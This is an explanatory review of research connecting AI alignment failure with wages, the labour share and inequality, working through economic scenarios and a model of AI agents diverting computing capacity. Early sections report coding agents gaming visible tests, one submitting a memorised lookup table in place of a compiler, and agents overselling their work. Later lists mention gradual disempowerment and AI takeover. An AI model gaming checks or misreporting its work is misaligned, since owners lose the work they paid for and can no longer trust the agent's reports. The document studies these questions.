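# AI alignment failure and its links to wages, the labour share and inequality

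## Alignment failure, wages and the labour share: what the terms mean and how they can be linked

Researchers have mostly studied two concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) separately. Safety researchers ask whether AI systems will do what people intend, which they call the alignment problem. Economists ask how AI will affect pay, jobs, and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. Some recent papers study these concerns together. An AI system good enough to replace a worker can also act in ways its owner never asked for, and the resulting losses may lower wages. A society that no longer needs workers may also find it harder to control AI systems.

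### What counts as an alignment failure

An alignment failure, or misalignment, occurs when an AI system acts on objectives that differ from what the people it should serve intend. For example, a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, to build a product, and judges the result by automated tests. The agent finds a way to pass the tests without delivering the software. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) analyses this case from the owner's side. The agent has used some of the owner's computing capacity to appear successful, which leaves less for the work the owner wanted. Pinter calls this diversion.

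Coding agents already do something similar. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small reader for data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, each covering a single feature. The researchers kept back another set that combined the same features the way a real user would. For a database, the visible tests checked selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. Every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. At the bad end of the range (the 90th percentile), the gap between the two scores widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent submitted a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

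The lookup table is a clear case. The average gap is less clear, because an agent that lacks the skill to make features work together will also fail the hidden tests, and weaker models did have larger gaps. This matters because Pinter does not count a debugging attempt that simply fails as diversion. Agents' reports to their users give a cleaner measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for "overselling", where the agent describes its work as more complete or better checked than the record supports, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the real coding sessions in one public dataset. An AI judge scored the sessions using a written rubric, so any errors it made affect the figure.

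A bad result does not prove misalignment either. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system can do harm by accident and that a misaligned one may happen to do none. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later did severe damage to society, a test based on consequences would classify the system as misaligned in retrospect, although it had done what people wanted at the time. Großmann would set the target in advance and judge the system against that. By this standard, a fall in wages after a firm adopts AI is not, on its own, evidence that the AI was misaligned.

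### Wages and the labour share can move apart

The wage is what a worker earns for a given amount of work, and what matters is how much it will buy. The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages and other compensation. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, computers and other capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official data showing that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019.

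It is tempting to read a falling labour share as falling pay. The arithmetic does not support that. Take an economy with a total income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, so that workers receive 60. Let income grow to 200 while the labour share drops to 45%. Workers now receive 90. If their number has not changed, the average wage has risen by half. The rule behind the example is

wage = labour share × (total income ÷ number of workers),

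and it follows that when income doubles, pay falls only if the labour share drops below half its old level, here below 30%. The opposite combination is possible too. If a disaster cuts income from 100 to 80 and the labour share rises to 70%, workers receive 56. Their share is higher and they are poorer.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share also raised output per hour. The estimate depends on markets being competitive. If the share falls because firms have the power to raise prices or hold down pay, they expect the fall to lower wages directly.

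Income inequality is how unevenly total income is divided among people, and it can grow even when everyone's income rises. Suppose the economy above has ten workers on equal pay, one of whom also owns all the capital. At first nine people have 6 each and the owner has 46, out of 100. After growth the nine have 9 each and the owner has 119, out of 200. All ten are better off, but the owner's share of total income has risen from 46% to almost 60%. Real ownership is less extreme, but capital is everywhere more concentrated than wages, which is why Autor and Kausik expect a lower labour share to increase inequality even where it brings higher pay. Wider ownership would reduce this effect. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

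### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Whether AI raises or lowers the labour share depends largely on how easily it can replace workers. Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as a van does for a driver. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as a self-driving van can replace the driver. Most pairs of inputs are partly both, so economists measure how substitutable they are with a number called the elasticity of substitution. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, defines it as how easily firms can switch between AI capital and human labour when relative prices change. As AI capital becomes more abundant relative to labour, the labour share rises if the elasticity is below 1, falls if it is above 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

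A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Autor and Kausik use it in the form

Y = A(αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of productivity, α sets the weight of capital, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Start with an income of 100 that workers and machine owners split evenly (α = 0.5). Then quadruple the machines and keep the same workers.

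| Elasticity of substitution | Total income | Paid to workers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 225 | 75 | 33% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, labour is a bottleneck, an essential input that limits output no matter how much there is of everything else. However many machines owners add, total income never passes 200, and as it nears that limit almost all of it goes to workers. With an elasticity of 2, income has no limit, and the owners' share of it keeps growing as they add machines.

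A bottleneck can also be a single task. Suppose each software feature sells for 100 and needs an hour of coding and an hour of human checking. If AI cuts the cost of the coding hour to 1, firms competing for checkers will bid the price of a checking hour up towards 99. That price will collapse once AI can check as well as people can.

Workers' pay rose in every row of the table, including the one where their share fell by a third. For pay to fall, something has to crowd workers out, and an obvious candidate is competition with AI for another input that both need, such as buildings and equipment. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, includes such an input and finds that more AI raises wages but lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is between 1 and about 3. Above about 3, more AI lowers both.

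Yango regards an elasticity of substitution high enough to cut wages as empirically implausible, and most of the estimates that Autor and Kausik list are between 0.5 and 1.5. Those studies measured capital in general, though, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* notes that estimates for traditional capital are not specific to AI. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, would by definition be close to a perfect substitute for human labour, so past estimates are weak evidence about its effect on wages.

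### Obeying the operator and serving everyone

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of AI alignment that people often conflate. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on third parties. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects.

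Their examples illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out the applicants' race because he wants no racial bias. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It works but also increases political polarisation, and Mark changes nothing when he learns this. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what Mark wants but harms others. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to it and receive no compensation.

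AI can also lower wages without malfunctioning. Korinek and Balwit write that AI systems that displace jobs without creating enough new ones reduce demand for labour, lower wages and add to inequality. Suppose again that total income is 100, and that workers and the owners of buildings and equipment receive 50 each. The owners then install AI that does the same work as people, as instructed, and supplies three times as much of it as the whole workforce, so the total amount of work quadruples. If the elasticity of substitution between work and buildings and equipment is 1, total income doubles to 200 and half of it still pays for work, whether people or AI do it. People now do only a quarter of the work, so they receive 25, half of what they had.

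Whether that is a failure of social alignment depends on what society wants. The change is an improvement if society judges it by everyone's combined consumption, which rises from 100 to 200, but a loss if society looks only at the worst-off. The owners have gained 125, so they could make up the workers' loss of 25 and still be 100 better off, but the market does not oblige them to. Korinek and Balwit do not want to ban job-replacing AI, and they think some of it is well worth having. They suggest that a society that cares about an equitable distribution could tax excessive automation and give the revenue to the workers who lose by it. They also admit that societies disagree about most such choices, so social alignment has a definite meaning only where there is broad agreement. They expect almost everyone to agree that nobody should build a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without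 making sure people have enough to live on.

The word "misalignment" can cover both kinds of failure, Ted's program and Mark's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, communities or society. Economic models need a narrower definition. Pinter's diversion is a failure of direct alignment, because the owner does not get the work they wanted. Other forecasters, such as the Anthropic Institute (part of the AI company Anthropic) in its economic scenarios, assume direct alignment and study only who gains and who loses.

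### Ways the two subjects can be linked

Researchers have proposed several routes between alignment failure and the incomes of workers, and the routes do not all point the same way.

- Failure lowers useful output. Computing capacity that an agent diverts makes nothing the owner can sell, and there is less income to divide. What happens to the labour share depends on the elasticity: useful AI has become scarcer, so below 1 it is the owners of AI who gain share.
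- Failure raises the need for human checking, or verification. Zhao and colleagues observe that coding agents already produce more code than any developer can review. Checking is paid work, so unreliable AI could hold wages up for as long as people are able to do the checking and firms are willing to pay for it.
- Displacement of workers weakens human control. Governments and firms have had to take some account of people because they needed their labour, and that pressure fades if AI replaces them, a process its theorists call gradual disempowerment.
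- AI systems come to own income themselves. Part of the capital share would then go to no human being at all, and the usual split between workers and owners would no longer account for everything people receive.
- AI takes control outright. After an AI takeover, in which AI makes the decisive choices and people can no longer overrule it, human incomes would depend on whatever the AI left to people, if there were still people to receive them.

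Inequality can also feed back into alignment. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, describes one chain: growth from AI changes inequality, inequality changes how people vote, votes change politicians' rules for AI, and those rules shape the race between AI firms, which may end in a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Each step is plausible, but the guide offers the chain as an example of what economists might study and doesn't estimate how strong any step is.

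Fast growth in AI capability could also drive both alignment failure and the fall in the labour share, without either causing the other. A more capable system can take over more of a worker's tasks, which raises the elasticity of substitution, and its work is harder for people to check. In that case, a policy that restored workers' incomes would do little about the failures. The evidence that greater capability leads to more failures is mixed. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the stronger models had smaller gaps between apparent and real success, which suggests that capability reduces this sort of failure. But the gap grew with the length of the task, and people give longer tasks to stronger models.

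## Forecasts that assume AI does what its owners want

Economists who forecast wages under AI usually assume direct alignment, meaning a firm that hands a task to an AI system gets the task done. Their results serve as a baseline for what happens to workers when AI does what its owners want. In one such forecast, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues work out how slower or faster AI progress would affect the United States economy up to 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not present them as predictions.

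### How AI capability turns into wages and unemployment

The model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. For each task, firms use a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Cognitive workers, who make up 62% of the workforce, have jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI does not automate, because the authors assume no rapid advance in robotics before 2030.

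Five numbers describe AI at any date:

- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, counted by the wages they earned before AI.
- d is how often people actually use AI on those tasks.
- a is the productivity gain each time they do. It is a logarithm, so 0.45 means a gain of 57%.
- ψ is the fraction of AI use that replaces the worker instead of assisting.
- ρ is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over.

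In the middle scenario m is 0.30 and d is 0.40 by 2030, so AI does 12% of the economy's work. Labour received 60% of income before AI, and total productivity therefore rises by about

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or 3%. How workers and owners split that gain depends on how quickly the economy can add capital:

change in wage ≈ m·d·a − (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × change in the rental price of capital.

If investors supplied any amount of capital at the old rental price, the last term would vanish and the wage would rise by about 5.5%. But AI needs computers and data centres, and the demand for them pushes up the rental price of capital. The paper assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price, so the rental price goes up by 4.6% and the wage by only about 2%.

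The labour share changes for three reasons. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task passes to the owners of capital, however small the saving. After accounting for new tasks, this lowers the labour share by 6.75% in the middle scenario. The work left to people becomes a bottleneck and attracts more spending, which adds back about 2%. More expensive capital lowers the share by another 1.5%. Together, these effects reduce it from 60% to a little over 56%.

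In the model, unemployment arises because wages and workers adjust slowly. As AI cuts the demand for cognitive workers, their wage falls, closing half the distance to its market level in a year. Until it gets there, firms employ fewer people than want the jobs. Those who lose their jobs can look elsewhere, but a software engineer does not become an electrician at once. The model gives a search outside one's own group 17% of the weight of a search inside it, a figure based on past job changes. The harsher scenarios use 8% and 4%, partly because many people would be searching at the same time.

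### Three scenarios for 2030

Without AI, the model economy grows by 2% a year, the labour share stays at 60%, and 3.8% of all workers and 2.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
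| AI use that replaces the worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task taken over (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
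| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a whole receive 0.5% more than they would have without AI. The average wage of people who still have jobs is nearly 10% higher. Almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who receive 81% more.

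Cognitive workers lose 31% of their total pay, and the other group gains nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. They add that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

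The wage results depend heavily on an assumption with little direct evidence behind it, that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the price of capital. If it grows by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% below the path without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at the old price, the average wage ends up 30.1% above that path. The labour share falls in both cases, to 41% and 49% respectively. The speed at which wages adjust affects whether the losses fall on cognitive workers generally, through lower pay, or on those who lose their jobs. If the cognitive wage could fall at once in the extreme scenario, it would drop by 42% and hardly anyone would be out of work for long. If it took seven years to make half the adjustment, it would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

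### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They listed eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would replace or assist workers, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

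About a quarter of adults think AI can already build and maintain a working software product, and 52% expect it to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will. The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks in the survey by 2030 but expects people to use it on only 40% of the tasks it can do.

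The researchers then ran the answers through their model. The median result for 2030 is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, a labour share of 57.2% and unemployment of 4.6%. Respondents did not forecast these figures themselves. The match is partly due to the method, because the researchers took every number they had not asked about, including the response of capital, from the substantial scenario. People also seem to judge AI differently when they think of their own jobs. Answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but the median cognitive worker expected it to handle only 27% of their own hours.

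### If AI goes on to learn every task

The 2030 scenarios stop while people still do most of the work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) follow automation further, towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They break work into elementary tasks and rank these by complexity, the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Machines do tasks below the frontier of automation as well as people do, while only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier moves up the ranking at a steady exponential rate.

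As the frontier rises, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks while machines spread over more and more. People keep a wage above the return on machines as long as

K ÷ Φ > L ÷ (1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the number of workers and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The left side is machines per automated task and the right side is workers per remaining task. With ten units of capital for each worker, the condition fails once machines can do 10/11 of all tasks. Beyond that point there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to work at tasks that machines do equally well, and from then on a person earns what a machine earns.

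The fall can be sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, again with ten units of capital for each worker, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and shortly afterwards they drop by about 85%. Investment delays the drop, because more machines raise the left side of the condition. Wages therefore depend on how fast the capital stock grows relative to automation.

If the complexity of human work has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. In the "business as usual" simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely.

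Even with an unlimited supply of hard tasks, wages keep rising forever only if automation is slow enough, as Korinek and Suh also state. Putting their paper's illustrative parameters into its formulas gives two turning points. Up to a rate of 9% of the remaining tasks a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. (The paper's proposition gives a limit of one here, apparently a slip.) Above 18%, automation outpaces investment, and wages fall to the return on machines and stay there.

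If complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about 3 years. With the paper's starting values, the wage drops from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. It then stays at 0.5 while the economy grows by 18% a year, so the labour share falls towards zero. Nottingham writes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the 20-year path inspired the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave that idea its name.

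In an intermediate case, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of tasks to people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse, capital catches up, and wages begin to recover around year nine.

Human tasks may have a maximum complexity because the brain has finite computing power. If so, the only tasks that can remain unautomated permanently are those society reserves for people, as it might with the work of judges or priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs could keep wages rising. A government could also slow automation to raise wages, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

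Korinek and Suh also extend their model in two ways. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on machines, even if task complexity is unlimited. When they automate research, technical progress speeds up, which raises the return on machines and wages with it. They expect both effects to operate but do not combine them in one model.

### Why a lower labour share can raise wages, and who loses anyway

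*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, explains why theory alone cannot settle whether full automation would raise or lower wages. Output would grow explosively while the labour share fell sharply, and either effect could be larger. Autor and Kausik tried to find out which has been larger so far. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages, because output per hour grows by more than enough to compensate.

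They then fitted the standard production function to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries, and estimated that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve. In the American data, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage, which implies that output per hour rises by about 3.4%. In the other countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and the authors estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

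Autor and Kausik's estimate comes from a formula fitted to decades of gradual change, and a sudden wave of automation may work differently. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, each 1% fall in the labour share comes with a wage rise of only about 0.3%, because capital is scarce for the first few years. With unlimited capital, the wage rise would be about 1%, still less than half of Autor and Kausik's estimate.

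An average also doesn't show which workers lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) identifies the likely losers by grouping workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. Substitutable workers, such as customer service staff, translators and routine coders, do work that AI can replace. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI. A third group, including doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. As AI improves, the wages of the third group rise in line with GDP, those of complementary workers rise faster, and those of substitutable workers fall in absolute terms.

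The mechanism is competition on price. A firm can buy a substitutable worker's output from a person or from an AI system, so that worker's wage has to match the price of AI. The price of AI in turn depends on the wages of the people who build it. During the transition, the equations imply

complementary wage ÷ substitutable wage = (constant × productivity of AI)^(1/α),

where α is the weight of complementary workers in building AI. If α is one half, doubling the productivity of AI quadruples the gap between the two wages. The number of workers of each kind does not appear in the formula, so training more engineers would not close the gap.

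This economy also has no capital. Workers build the AI, and when AI firms compete, all income goes to workers. The labour share therefore stays at 100%, yet substitutable workers still end up poorer. A stable labour share would not protect them, and a falling one would not necessarily hurt the average worker.

Jackson and Kanik calculate the taxes on complementary workers that would compensate substitutable workers for their losses. The tax rate needed to keep substitutable workers at their old level of consumption rises at first, then falls as the rest of the economy grows richer. The rate needed to keep their share of GDP constant goes on rising. If a single firm controls AI, it charges more and sells less, which slows the fall in substitutable workers' wages but leaves less income to share out. Early on, a tax on the monopolist's profits would not raise enough to cover the workers' losses.

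### The case for small effects, and the data so far

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI will add little to output. He published his estimate as a working paper in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Korinek and colleagues use the same basic calculation, multiplying the share of tasks by the saving on each, and describe the 1.6% of GDP in their modest scenario as only slightly more than his figure. The disagreement is mainly over how many tasks AI can do, how often people will use it and how much it saves. These can change quickly, and Acemoglu's estimate predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

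Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the faster growth, because part of it came before generative AI was in wide use and the official figures do not separate out AI's effect.

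US workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, so the bureau must have revised that figure upwards since. The bureau's measure gives lower numbers than the one behind the 60% in the scenarios, so only the direction of change is comparable.

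Hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 1.0% over the year, about half as fast as productivity, while the labour share fell. That fits Autor and Kausik's claim that a lower share can come with higher pay, though a single year is weak evidence. The record low in the labour share does not show that AI has begun to take workers' income. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. At that level, their formulas imply that the labour share would fall by less than one percentage point, even with the extreme scenario's settings. They call the labour market effects so far relatively muted, and point out that the same would be true whether the effects were going to stay small or a much larger change had only just begun.

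In July 2026 Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. This is compatible with a small effect on output, because AI can take over many tasks while doing them only slightly more cheaply than people, which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues model a case of this kind, combining the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's rate of replacement and a scarce supply of capital. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

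Acemoglu also signed "We Must Act Now", a short statement of 13 July 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Nearly 200 economists and tech leaders warn* (2026). More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed it, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Sixteen were Nobel laureates, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Korinek as one of the four organisers. The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more, and far faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

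The statement shows that many economists now take large effects seriously, but it contains no forecast, and economists still disagree about jobs. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect employment. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

### Who controls AI and who receives its income

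None of these models contains an AI system that acts against its owner's wishes. In the one by Korinek and colleagues, firms decide which tasks go to AI and always receive the full productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks and political economy, among other forces, and say that any of these could be important in any scenario. They write that "the returns accrue to capital's owners" but do not say who those owners are, and some of the capital may come from abroad. They also acknowledge that discussing inequality would require more variety among workers than their two groups allow, and that their framework does not cover which institutions could spread the gains.

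Korinek and Suh mention existential risk only when they review earlier research. In their main model, a single representative household owns all the labour and capital. When wages collapse, the household loses labour income but gains far more capital income, so nobody in the model becomes poor. They suggest a fuller analysis of distribution as a next step. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel base their argument about AI and inequality on the concentration of capital, which this model leaves out.

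Autor and Kausik treat automation as a change in how firms combine capital and labour, and firms remain in charge of both. They worry that if workers own little capital, a falling labour share could threaten the stability of democratic governments, as concentrated mineral wealth has done elsewhere. In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI is an input that firms buy and that does a substitutable worker's job perfectly. The income from AI goes either to the people who build it or to a monopolist.

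In 2026 slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek states the missing condition, writing that the price of goods made by machines keeps falling "in aligned scenarios".

The 2030 scenarios could account for unreliable AI in one place, the productivity gain per use. The survey question about time savings already told people to count time spent checking and fixing AI's work. Suppose AI agents wasted effort or needed so much checking that the gain in the substantial scenario were only half as large. AI would still be cheaper than a worker, so firms would have reason to automate just as much. Under the model's approximate formulas, the average wage would then be 0.3% below the path without AI instead of 2.4% above it. Workers would lose the same tasks, and a much smaller productivity gain would offset the loss.

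## When AI agents divert resources: a model of wages and common losses

Halving the productivity gain in the 2030 scenarios treats unreliable AI as a fixed discount on output. In a model by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, the discount varies because wages affect how much computing capacity AI agents waste, and that waste in turn affects wages.

### The agent, the firm and the common loss

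Every firm owns some computing capacity, A, and hands it to an AI agent. Three things then happen in order:

1. The agent splits the capacity into useful work, a, and diversion, b, so that a + b = A.
2. The firm hires labour, L, to go with the useful work. Its output is zL^ℓ·a^γ, where z is productivity and the exponents ℓ and γ set how strongly output responds to labour and to useful AI work.
3. With probability q, a common loss destroys part of the economy's output. Workers and owners then keep the same fraction, ρ, of what they earned.

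The probability of the loss is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total diversion by all agents and ξ sets how fast the probability grows with X. An agent's unauthorised actions can reach systems outside its own firm, and a fault at one firm can spread through software that many firms share. Pinter mentions a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, after which researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied. Each firm is too small to change X noticeably, so owners ignore the danger that their own agents add.

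The agent chooses the split that gives the highest value of

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀).

Here m = 1 − q + ρq is the fraction of its profit that a firm can expect to keep after the common loss. The other term is the proxy score, which reflects apparent achievements that the owner would not pay for, such as a gamed test. The weight ψ measures how much the score matters to the agent. Diversion has diminishing returns, and once the agent has diverted b₀, another unit adds half as much to the score as the first did.

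The owner knows this formula but cannot enforce a split. The agent has some reason to care about profit. For example, the firm's revenue may pay for the agent's computing budget. The mechanism needs this assumption because an agent with no interest in profit would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

### Lower wages restrain the agent, and danger does the opposite

If agents everywhere cut their useful work by half, output falls by 13%, using the values from the paper's main example (ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2). Firms want fewer workers at the old wage because there is less useful AI work for people to build on, so the wage has to fall by 13% to restore full employment. An extra unit of useful work now adds 74% more to profit, so the agent gives up more each time it diverts, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

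Scarcity accounts for most of the increase in the extra profit from one more unit. That profit would have risen by 59% even if the wage had not changed. The rest of the increase comes from lower wages, so part of what restrains the agents is a pay cut for the workers.

The common loss works against this. More diversion makes the loss more likely, which reduces the profit firms can expect to keep. Useful work then becomes less rewarding to the agent while the proxy score keeps its value, so the agent diverts more and the loss becomes more likely still.

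This feedback depends on the loss reducing profit by a larger proportion than it reduces the score. Pinter justifies this assumption by arguing that a coding agent gets credit for a passed test today even if a later loss cuts the firm's income from the software. If the loss reduced profit and the score in the same proportion, the danger would cancel out of the agent's choice. Diversion would still endanger everyone, but the danger would no longer lead to more diversion.

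### Three outcomes from one set of numbers

Pinter's main example uses A = 1, b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and T = 1, where T combines productivity and the size of the workforce. It also uses ρ = 0.01, so a common loss destroys 99% of income. With labour supply equal to 1, output is a^0.2 and the wage is 40% of output.

An equilibrium is a level of diversion at which agents' expectations about X turn out to be right. At X = 0.03, useful work is 0.97, output is 0.97^0.2 = 0.994 and the wage is 0.398. The probability of the loss is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%, so people can expect to keep 86% of their income, and the expected wage is 0.34. The agent has no reason to change its split, because an extra unit of useful work adds 0.86 × 0.2 × 0.994 ÷ 0.97 = 0.177 to expected profit, and an extra unit of diversion adds 0.023 ÷ 0.13 = 0.177 to its score.

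The same sums also balance at about 0.35 and 0.87.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted (X) | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Output before the loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Wage before the loss | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Income people can expect to keep (m) | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Expected wage after the loss | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
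| Labour share | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Price discipline is strongest in the last column, where one more unit of useful work would add 1.05 to output, against 0.20 in the low-diversion case. But the fraction of income that firms can expect to keep is nearly 40 times smaller, and the agents still divert resources.

Diverting 87% of the computing capacity lowers the wage before the common loss by only about a third, because AI has a fairly small weight in production. The rest of the fall in the expected wage, from 0.26 to 0.006, comes from the common loss.

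The loss does not change the labour share. Labour and useful AI work have an elasticity of substitution of 1 in this production function, so workers always receive the fraction ℓ of output, and the loss reduces the incomes of workers and owners by the same proportion. The labour share is therefore the same in an economy with an expected wage of 0.34 as in one with an expected wage of 0.006.

The labour share can even rise as workers become poorer. Pinter solves another version of the model in which the firm hires before the agent splits the capacity and cannot revise its hiring afterwards. Hiring another engineer now has a second benefit because it makes useful AI work more valuable, so the agent diverts less. Firms bid up wages to get this benefit. The three levels of diversion stay the same, but the paper's formula now gives labour shares of about 41%, 44% and 49%, with the largest share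 in the outcome that leaves workers poorest.

The outcome depends on how much diversion agents expect from one another. If they expect little, they expect firms to keep most of their profit, and they divert little. If they expect a lot, useful work seems hardly worth doing, and they divert a lot. The middle outcome, 0.35, is a tipping point. If agents start by expecting slightly more diversion than that and keep revising their expectation to match what they then do, each round multiplies the gap by about 1.4, and diversion climbs to 0.87. If they start slightly below, it falls to 0.03. This describes one updating rule, and Pinter does not model how a real economy would move between equilibria.

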